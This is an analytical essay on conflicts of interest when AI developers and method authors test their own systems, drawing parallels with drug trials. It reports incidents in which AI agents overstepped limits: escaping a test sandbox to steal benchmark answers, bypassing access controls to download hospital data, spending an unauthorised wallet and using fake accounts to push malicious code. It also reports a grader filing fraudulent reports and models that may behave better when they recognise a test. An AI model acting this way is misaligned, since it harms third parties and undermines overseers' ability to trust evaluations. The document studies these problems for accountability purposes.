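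| Who made the comparison | Whole papers: newer method better | Separate analyses within papers: newer method better |
|---|---|---|
| Originators of the newer method | 94.7% (18 of 19) | 83.2% (of 164) |
| Neutral authors | 64.3% (of 77) | 61.2% (of 667) |

If newer methods were no better than older ones, they would win half the time. They won more than half of the neutral comparisons, so there was real progress. But their margin above 50% was about two-thirds smaller when other teams ran the comparisons, whichever way the wins were counted.

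These percentages show how often a method won, but not by how much. Buchka and colleagues call their study illustrative, because they did not search the literature systematically, and the person who extracted the results knew which papers were neutral. Part of the gap may also come from publication bias.

### Whether originators know best how to run their method

When a method does badly in a re-test, its originators can reply that the other team ran it badly. Therapists and the originators of prevention programmes make the same defence, but it is easier to check in machine learning. Researchers can publish their code and exact settings for anyone to run, which therapists cannot do with their skill.

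Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues ran the originators' code with the settings the originators had reported as best, and simple methods still often outperformed the new ones. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (2026), on methods that combine language models with graphs, instead compares simple baselines, with 50 tuning trials each, against the scores that the originators published. A poor re-run therefore cannot explain the result, but this approach covers only studies whose division of the data into training and test sets can be recovered.

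Originators' skill with their own method can explain its high score, but it doesn't explain a low score for the baseline. In the language-model and optimizer re-tests, the largest documented change was in the baseline. Melis and colleagues improved all three designs, the old one most. Wen and colleagues made the baseline optimizer, AdamW, up to twice as fast by changing one number. The originators had run the older methods poorly, though they may well have run their own expertly.

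The reply is stronger for methods that depend heavily on their settings. Qiu and colleagues' results suggest that a careful team using the wrong scaling rule could fail to reproduce a real advantage. Akhtar and colleagues' results show how this can happen at small scale. The table gives the average shortfall from the best of the 23 configurations when a team can try only some of them.

| Configurations tried | AdamW | Muon |
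|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

A team that tries one configuration of each optimizer will tend to underrate Muon, but the difference is small after ten tries. Sensitivity to settings is also a drawback for users, most of whom will not have the originator's experience.

Neutral teams can also disagree. Another large benchmark, published at about the same time as Wen and colleagues' first, ranked two other optimizers above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this mostly to the other team using much smaller batches of text at each training step. Each result may be correct for its own conditions, so a single neutral comparison is not enough to show which method is best.

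*Benchmarking in cluster analysis* (2018) recommends that a team running a neutral comparison should, as a group, be about equally familiar with all the methods. This is a useful addition to independence, because an independent team that has used AdamW for years could still favour it by knowing it better. Re-testers could also ask each method's originators to propose the range of settings, much as Heres and colleagues suggested letting a rival manufacturer propose the doses of its own drug. The re-testers would then give every method the same number of tries and run the final tests themselves.

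## Which result an AI company wants when it tests its own model

Researchers who invent a machine-learning method want it to score higher than its rivals. Companies that build and release AI models want high scores on some tests and low scores on others. A drug company's preferences are more consistent, because it wants every trial to show that its drug works and is safe. Benefit and harm are usually separate outcomes in a drug trial, but an AI model's skill at breaking into computers can be both a selling point and a danger.

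### Preferred results by type of test

| Type of test | Example | Result the company usually wants | When it might want the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful ability | Share of mathematics problems solved | High | A high score would suggest that the model needs stricter safety tests |
| Dangerous ability | Share of software flaws the model can exploit | Low | A high score would impress investors or customers |
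| Misbehaviour | How often the model lies or exceeds its instructions | Low | A striking failure would support the company's view on regulation, or make a delay look responsible |

Which result a company prefers depends on what that result would require it to do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to add safeguards or pause if a model reached certain levels of ability. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure, so his account is evidence of an incentive but not of a biased result. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026. It now has less reason to want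 low scores, but a high score also has less effect on what it does.

In August 2025 xAI committed to not releasing any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. One score just under a limit could easily be chance, but a long run of them would suggest that a company was adjusting its models or tests until the models passed. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which tracks violations of AI companies' safety policies and so has its own reason to find them.

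An AI company may also welcome alarming results about its own model. OpenAI published a report on a new model that it had stopped using internally because of misbehaviour. The blogger Zvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that the company kept the report off its official account because it worried that people would see it as self-promotional hype. If so, OpenAI knew that bad news about a model can advertise its power.

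A company that wants regulation can cite alarming results as evidence that it is needed, and a company whose model is late can present the delay as caution. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that OpenAI paused GPT-6 Astra about a month before releasing it because the model had triggered safety protocols. A company would announce a delay in much the same way whether the safety problem was real or a convenient excuse, so outsiders cannot infer the motive from the delay.

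### Testers, managers and shareholders

People within a company can want different results. Managers responsible for a launch usually want results that let it go ahead. Safety testers may want to find problems, because finding them shows that their work is useful and because some testers took the job out of concern about AI. That concern resembles researcher allegiance, except that it favours alarming results. But testers who also helped make the model safer have a reason to want that work to look successful.

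Shares give staff a financial interest whichever team they work in. Suppose a tester owns shares worth $2 million, and reporting a dangerous ability would delay a launch and cut the company's value by 5%. The tester would lose $100,000 by reporting it. Both sides in the medical dispute over conflicts of interest would count this as a conflict.

The direction of this interest is harder to predict than a drug company's. The same report could raise the share price if investors saw it as a sign of a powerful model. A disaster that the tests should have caught could also cost shareholders far more than a delay, which gives them a reason to test honestly. A tester who can sell shares next month gains from a successful launch and avoids most of the later losses, while one who must hold them for years is exposed to those losses.

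Comparing testers who own shares in the company with testers who do not could show whether ownership affects results. If every tester owns shares, a comparison within the company cannot show the effect of ownership, just as allegiance cannot explain differences between trials whose researchers all prefer the same therapy.

Outside testers can depend on an AI company even if they own no shares in it. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, said that companies give access to unreleased models voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side."

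### The same ability in two reports

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company advertised a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 78.5%, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra was also OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk. Both results describe the same skill, but the first would please customers who want to find flaws in their own software, while the second would alarm anyone worried about attacks.

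OpenAI reported a high level of ability in both places, which is evidence against the idea that companies always play down dangerous abilities. But it would have had difficulty rating the model's hacking ability as low after advertising a perfect score on a hacking test. When a company publishes both kinds of result, readers can check one against the other. They have less to compare for dangerous abilities that do little to sell a model, such as knowledge useful for making biological weapons.

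OpenAI has continued to publish high risk ratings. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, Critical for cybersecurity, High for biological and chemical risks, and High for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

Google's claims about one model's performance and safety testing were hard to reconcile. In February 2026, it released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new safety evaluations after any "material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about them, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had also done further evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

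Both of Google's positions could be correct if the gain came from giving the same model more time to think. But more thinking time might also improve dangerous abilities, and the old evaluations could not show whether it had. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects the updated Deep Think had been running on that model from the start.

A company can also accept an unwelcome rating but dispute which safeguards the rating requires. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's own framework seemed to require safeguards against misbehaviour by a model with that rating. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It acknowledged that it had no robust way to test for that ability.

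### How elicitation changes a score

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. Testers can do this by writing better instructions, supplying tools, allowing more thinking time or letting the model try again. The score will be below the model's real ability if they do too little of this, and will reflect help that users will not have if they do too much.

| Type of test | Too little elicitation | Too much elicitation |
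|---|---|---|
| Useful ability | The model looks worse than it is | Customers may expect more than they will get |
| Dangerous ability | The model looks safer than it is | The risk from ordinary users looks too high, though skilled attackers may provide the same help |
| Misbehaviour | Easy or artificial tests miss real failures | Contrived tests provoke failures that seldom happen in use |

A company that wanted to look good on every test would put a lot of effort into eliciting useful abilities and little into eliciting dangerous ones. It could do this without falsifying anything, and its staff might not notice the imbalance, because people look for a mistake when a model scores poorly on a useful task but welcome a low score on a dangerous one.

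The number of attempts is a simple example. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts in a test of reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program works. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, the success rate per attempt would be about 70%, since 1 − 0.3⁴ is 99.2%. The higher figure is relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, while the lower one matters more to a customer who needs the first answer to be right.

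Outside testers can also fail to draw out a model's full abilities, even if they have no wish to help the company. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often share a single access point with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. On a test of dangerous abilities, a shortage of time and computing tends to produce low scores, which the company usually prefers.

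How often a model misbehaves in a test depends on how well the test imitates situations in which models go wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test they were taking. OpenAI then built a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Without the safeguards used in the released product, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%.

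That is a large improvement, but even no failures in 100 trials would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. The test was also OpenAI's own and was based on a known failure that the company had strong reason to fix, so it may not detect other kinds of failure. Chan warned that models are learning to recognise when someone is evaluating them, and a model that does so may behave better in tests than in ordinary use.

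### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Each model's score depends on these votes and on the strength of its opponents. A high position is good publicity. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

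In a simulation, testing ten versions and keeping the best raised the expected score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes against the other model. As with heavily tuned machine-learning methods, part of such a gain may be real and the rest is luck. Users may not get even the real part, because Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the leaderboard version was the one available to the public.

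Private testing also gives companies data, because each vote comes with a real user's question that a company can use to train its next model. OpenAI and Google each received about 20% of the Arena's data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights received about 30% between them. In an experiment, Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a test made from similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model got better at answering the kinds of questions people ask on the Arena, but it may not have improved as much at anything else.

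Private testing makes sense because developers need feedback on unfinished models and voters should not know whose model they are judging. Singh and colleagues accept these reasons and object mainly to hidden scores. They recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. Companies could still test privately before a release, but it would be harder for them to present the best of 27 results as if it were the only one.

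The critics had an interest too. Several worked for Cohere, an AI developer with its own models on the Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than competitors' models. They disclose this in the paper. Cohere would benefit if the Arena accepted their complaint about unequal treatment, but the count of Meta's private versions does not depend on their opinion of the site.

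### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, its research chief Mark Chen said that every other model scored below 2% on FrontierMath, and that o3 could score over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while answering. Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and found that it scored about 10%, according to Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*.

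Both scores can be accurate. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* explains that the 25% was probably an upper limit from a version with more computing than the one OpenAI released. Chen had also mentioned the extra computing, and OpenAI said it had tuned the released model for speed. A company can reasonably report what a new system can do at its best, especially to researchers who want to know what will soon be cheap to run.

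But customers could not buy the system that had scored 25%, and comparing it with other models was fair only if they had used similar amounts of computing. In a safety report, the higher score would have been the more cautious one to publish, because it comes closer to what the model could do for someone with plenty of money. A company that used the 25% in its advertising and the 10% in its assessment of dangerous abilities would be choosing whichever number made its model look better in each case.

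OpenAI had also paid for the test. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems. The institute admitted that it had not been clear enough about the relationship. OpenAI had seen many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them, and Epoch AI kept a separate set of problems private. Comparing a model's scores on the problems OpenAI had seen with its scores on the private ones would show whether access had helped.

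Epoch AI later published a score less than half as high as the one announced by the company that had paid for the problems. This is the opposite of a sponsorship effect, though it is only one case. Both scores are now long out of date, and OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

### Two setups for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, so a model must work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives models from different companies the same basic software. OpenAI was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, and looked for the cause.

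OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard setup discarded the private reasoning of the company's model, Sol, after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, it also lost the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old material with a summary, as it does in its own products. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

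According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it avoided company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize later began publishing results from both setups.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the company's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI's own test, public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
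| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The last two rows come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 80% on the standard setup, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI could therefore claim a perfect score in November, while Anthropic could claim the best score under equal conditions.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that the standard setup compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapted setup measures how well a model works with the features its maker designed for it. A customer who uses OpenAI's own software has more reason to care about the adapted result. Extra spending might explain o3's higher score, but it does not explain Astra's, because Astra's best adapted run cost about $19,000 and its best standard run about $26,000.

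Comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% exaggerates the improvement between the two models because the scores come from different setups. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase. OpenAI gave the 99.9% at the start of its launch announcement. ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores the same day, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, so readers could also find the 62.7%.

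The results also show how much elicitation alone can change a score. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. A tester could have reported anything from 17.5% to 99.9% for the same model without inventing any data. If ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous ability, the low score would make the model seem much safer than it is.

OpenAI's investigation of Sol's low score was good science and found a real problem. OpenAI wrote that this was not the first time it had traced a surprisingly low score on a public benchmark to discarded reasoning. The company would need to be just as suspicious of low scores on its tests of dangerous abilities, where discarding reasoning would make a model look safer than it is.

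### Unflattering results that companies publish

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published reports of 19 cases in which its AI agents, models that act on their own, did things nobody had authorised. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes several. One model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital data, after repeatedly questioning in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet that testers had not given it and used the money to complete a task.

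Some reports also described problems with OpenAI's tests. In the hospital case, a second AI model graded the first one's work and did not consistently flag the behaviour as a problem. In the most recent incident, on 6 October, an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own findings. An unreliable grader can distort a company's results even if nobody there wants a particular answer.

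These disclosures are evidence of openness. OpenAI marked two of the four cases it added in October as "critical", and OpenAI itself found the wallet case. A company that cared only about looking safe would probably have withheld some of these cases.

Less generous explanations are also possible. OpenAI created the disclosure page after the Hugging Face attack, which Hugging Face's own security team had noticed. In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on an old German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed this and promised a framework for reporting such incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI published six more cases (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026).

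Failures by an old model can also make its replacement look better. The wallet case involved a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family, and OpenAI disclosed it after launching GPT-6 Astra, which it called its most aligned model. This cannot explain every disclosure, because the October incident happened after Astra's launch.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about such failures only because companies chose to reveal them. They support a bill in the US Congress that would create licensed outside verifiers. Outsiders do sometimes find out, as they did in the wiki case a month after the article, but there the agents had left thousands of posts on a public website. A disappointing benchmark run, or an alarming result from a test on the company's own computers, leaves nothing for outsiders to find.

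Companies also cannot disclose what they have not noticed. The four cases OpenAI added in October all happened in June, but it did not know about three of them until August or September. After OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, when a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet.

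The number of published incidents is a poor way to compare companies' safety. Suppose company A has 40 incidents, detects 20 and publishes all 20. Company B has 100, detects 20 and publishes 10. Company B looks twice as safe, although it had 2.5 times as many incidents.

Incidents that outsiders find on their own could help estimate how many a company has left unpublished. If outsiders found ten and the company had already published four of them, that would suggest it publishes about 40% of its incidents. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of incident outsiders can find, and it would be little help in estimating how many test scores go unpublished.

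## How far the medical findings apply to AI companies' tests

Researchers who suspect a drug company of hiding failed trials can look for them in a registry or in the FDA's files, but they usually have no similar source for checking an AI developer's tests. The table compares the two settings.

| Question | Company-funded drug trials | AI companies' tests of their own models |
|---|---|---|
| Who designs the test? | Usually the company, after review by an ethics committee and often a regulator | Usually the company, which may also use public benchmarks that others designed |
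| Do others test the same thing? | Often, because rivals and public funders can study a drug for decades | Often for a released model, but only with the company's permission for an unreleased one |
| Do outsiders know the full set of tests? | To a large extent, for trials since 2005 | Rarely |
| Do researchers register their plans? | Yes, for most trials | No general registry exists, though some companies publish danger thresholds in advance |
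| Who can get the raw data? | The regulator, and sometimes outside researchers | The company and any evaluators it admits, though anyone can produce new data by running a released model |

On the points in the third and fourth rows, AI testing resembles drug research before 2005, when the sponsorship effect in psychiatric trials seems to have been larger. On the point in the second row, released models are easier to check than drugs have ever been.

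A recent example shows how much the last row can matter. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose how much they depended on redacted evidence. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge between them without seeing it.

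### Mechanisms that carry over

An AI company can choose a flattering comparison, much as a drug company can choose the dose of a rival's drug. Suppose beginners complete 20% of the steps in a dangerous laboratory task with a search engine, 28% with a company's previous model and 30% with its new one. The new model adds 10 percentage points over the search engine but only 2 over the previous model. A company that wants to report little extra danger can use the second comparison. If it does so for five releases in a row, the share of steps beginners complete can rise by 10 points while each report shows a rise of only 2.

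Stopping rules, which determine when researchers stop collecting data, can also bias a result. If researchers analyse a drug trial at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant difference, a useless drug's chance of appearing to differ from placebo rises from 5% to about 14%. Trials that allow early analyses therefore use stricter significance thresholds.

AI developers face a similar problem when they adjust a model and re-test it until it passes. Suppose a company will release a model only if it misbehaves in at most 3 of 100 test cases, and the model's true rate of misbehavior is 5%. The model has a 26% chance of passing by luck. If the company tests it five times, with new cases each time and changes that have no effect, the chance of at least one pass is 77%. Re-testing after a repair is good engineering, but once the model passes, the company should test it again on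 new cases and accept that result even if the model fails.

Selective reporting is probably easier for an AI company than for a drug company. A drug trial takes years, and doctors, patients and an ethics committee all know about it. An AI company can run a benchmark in an afternoon without anyone outside the company knowing.

The wording of conclusions matters most in safety reports, because their main finding is often a phrase rather than a number. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the case on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) consists of eight main claims, with verdicts such as "very unlikely", "low" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A doctor can compare an abstract with the symptom scores, but it is much harder to check whether "low" is the right word for the risk of an unprecedented event. Anthropic lists reasons for doubt, including that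 models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report also includes a review of the assessment, but the reviewer is Anthropic's own model, Claude, and so is hardly independent.

### Why a medical effect size does not transfer

Discounting AI companies' results by the Cochrane review's risk ratio of 1.27 would have no clear meaning. The ratio is based on how often studies favour the sponsor's product, whereas an AI company may want a high score on one test and a low score on another. Applying the ratio can also be arithmetically impossible. If independent evaluators would find the risk low in nine cases out of ten, a ratio of 1.27 would require companies to find it low in more than eleven cases out of ten.

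The medical figures also reflect particular practices, such as leaving trials unpublished or giving a rival drug at a poor dose, and they vary widely even within medicine. Dragioti and colleagues, for example, found a much smaller allegiance effect for CBT than for some other therapies. There is therefore no reason to expect any of these figures to hold for software. The medical findings do support the weaker inference that people with a stake in a result tend to get it more often when they control the test and the report. Estimating how much more often this happens in AI requires data from AI.

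### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The most direct evidence so far comes from METR's reviews of reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low. METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

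The reason for the low rating matters because models' abilities are growing quickly. If a model is safe only because it is not yet able to do great harm, the next model may not be safe.

METR had given a similarly divided verdict in May on Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion after seeing later evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed on the company's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model, which METR thought was too small and not detailed enough. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. If a negative answer meant that the model could not do the work, as seems likely, the mistake helped Anthropic's case. But a single careless error would help the company half the time,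 so this one is weak evidence of bias.

METR and Anthropic reached the same verdict both times, so counting verdicts would show no sponsorship effect here. But they disagreed about how well the evidence supported the verdict. The Cochrane review found a similar problem in drug studies, where conclusions agreed with results less often if a company had funded the study.

These reviews do not measure how much Anthropic's interests affected its results. The October review, which Jurkovic and colleagues describe as "relatively lightweight", used only Anthropic's internal report. A reviewer who reads only a company's report can find weak arguments in it but not tests that the company ran and left out. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

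Exchanging drafts can also hide disagreements. While METR was preparing its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR and Anthropic both revised their documents. The revisions probably improved the documents, but they make it harder to know what each side would have written alone. In May 2026, METR addressed this problem by publishing its original review alongside the updated one.

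METR had much deeper access for a later review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A company's interests could affect a decision about a threshold more than a general rating, because crossing a threshold can oblige the company to act.

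Two teams have also analysed the same case of misbehaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but had left the model connected to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs. It used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

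Anthropic and the institute both published analyses in October. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. The first explanation would be good news for Anthropic, while under the second a good result would be weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. METR (2026) raised the same doubt in March about Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. As in the antipsychotic trials, there was more room to disagree about the interpretation of the results than about the results themselves.

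### When two companies tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on both companies' public models. Both relaxed some of their usual safeguards to make this possible and published the results in August. If each company's interests had decided the outcome, its own models should have done best on its own tests.

When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, they did not consistently favor their own. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better overall, but it was more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting users who tried to talk them out of their safety rules. On questions designed to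 provoke false statements, Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which led to fewer errors but made them less useful.

This exchange looked at results as well as at who studies what, and it is mildly encouraging. It resembles the two-clinic trials of psychotherapy, but Anthropic and OpenAI used different measures of success, so it cannot show whether they would get different results from the same test. Each company also knew that the other was about to publish results on its models, which may have made both more polite.

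A company's own tests may not favour its models. Staff often write a test after seeing their model fail at a task, which makes the test hard for that model. If they then train the model to pass, the test becomes easy for it. Outsiders can't interpret the scores without knowing whether the company did this training.

### Studies of coverage and industry ties

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. They scored how fully these covered seven topics, such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, from 0 for nothing to 3 for a detailed account. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

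The method probably exaggerates this gap. Reuel and colleagues found outside papers by searching for evaluations of each topic and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so nearly all of them had something detailed to report. A developer's report, however, got a zero for every topic it left out. Comparing developers with one another is fairer, and whether a developer is for-profit seems to matter little. Among reports released with models, those from companies averaged 0.56, the same as those from non-profits. Those from universities averaged 0.77 and those from government bodies 0.36.

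The interviews give better evidence of a motive for not reporting. One of the ten interviewees, discussing environmental costs, said that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect other business measures or are legally required. Reporting on environmental costs fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023, although earlier reports show that developers could provide this information.

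Reuel and colleagues measured coverage and detail, not bias in the results, so a detailed report of a badly designed test could score 3. They also found that outsiders can't fill every gap, because only developers know how much their models cost to train or how they treat the workers who label data. Just 8% of developers' reports mentioned those workers' conditions.

The other study covers social media, where outside researchers have long depended on companies for data. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft through employment, funding or joint research. Readers could have learned of a tie from the article itself in only 20%. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing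 interests, 42% had a tie.

Some of these ties are slight. An author who had recently written a paper with a Microsoft employee counted as tied even if the new article was about Twitter. But the researchers also missed many ties. When they checked editors' CVs, they found that public data had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those editors.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. This pattern is consistent with companies preferring to draw attention to users' behaviour. But the study did not test whether tied and independent researchers reach different conclusions on the same topic. It also could not determine whether companies had changed researchers' interests or supported people already working on convenient topics.

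Their findings on concentration may be more relevant to AI testing. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of company support, measured in years, and authors with six or more articles in these journals almost always had a tie. Academic editors had recent ties in about a third of the articles they handled. When a field depends on companies for access, the people who know it best and judge others' work may nearly all have worked with those companies. The same could easily happen in AI testing, because few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models.

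### Arguments against applying the medical findings

Anyone with an account can repeat many tests on a released AI model, often cheaply. GPT-6 Astra's best runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $19,000 to $26,000, whereas a large company-funded drug trial typically costs over $20 million. Checks can also come much sooner than in medicine. Epoch AI published its own score for o3 four months after OpenAI's announcement, but the reanalysis of Study 329 appeared 14 years after the original paper. An AI company that exaggerates a benchmark score therefore risks quick embarrassment, which may restrain it more than the possibility of a reanalysis years later restrains a drug company.

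However, outsiders can repeat tests only on the models they can use. Anthropic's August report also covered Model 2, an internal system that the company has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Even for released models, tests of dangerous abilities often need a version without the usual safeguards, as in the UK institute's test of Mythos 5. Low costs also make it easier for a company to run a test many times and publish only the best result.

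Reputation restrains companies less when their claims are vague. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' statements about losing control of their models are too general for anyone to verify or disprove. Epoch AI could check OpenAI's score for o3 by repeating the test, but no single re-test can disprove a claim that a risk is "low".

Companies do sometimes volunteer information that damages their reputations. Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August. It also disclosed that its filters against help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. But, as with OpenAI's incident reports, such admissions do not show how much a company has withheld.

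The best argument for in-house testing is that a developer's staff know how to get the most out of their model and can inspect its training and private reasoning. Replacing them with outsiders who have only a few days could make a dangerous model look safer than it is.

That is a good reason to involve the developer's staff in running the tests, but a much weaker reason to let the company choose which tests count, decide which results to publish and write the conclusions. One team can supply the skill needed to run the tests while another measures and analyses the results, as in trials of prevention programmes.

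### Proposals for independent testing

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

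Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can redact certain categories of sensitive information and decides what falls into those categories. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners working inside the banks they oversee. The comparison overstates METR's independence, because METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, while a bank cannot send its government examiners away.

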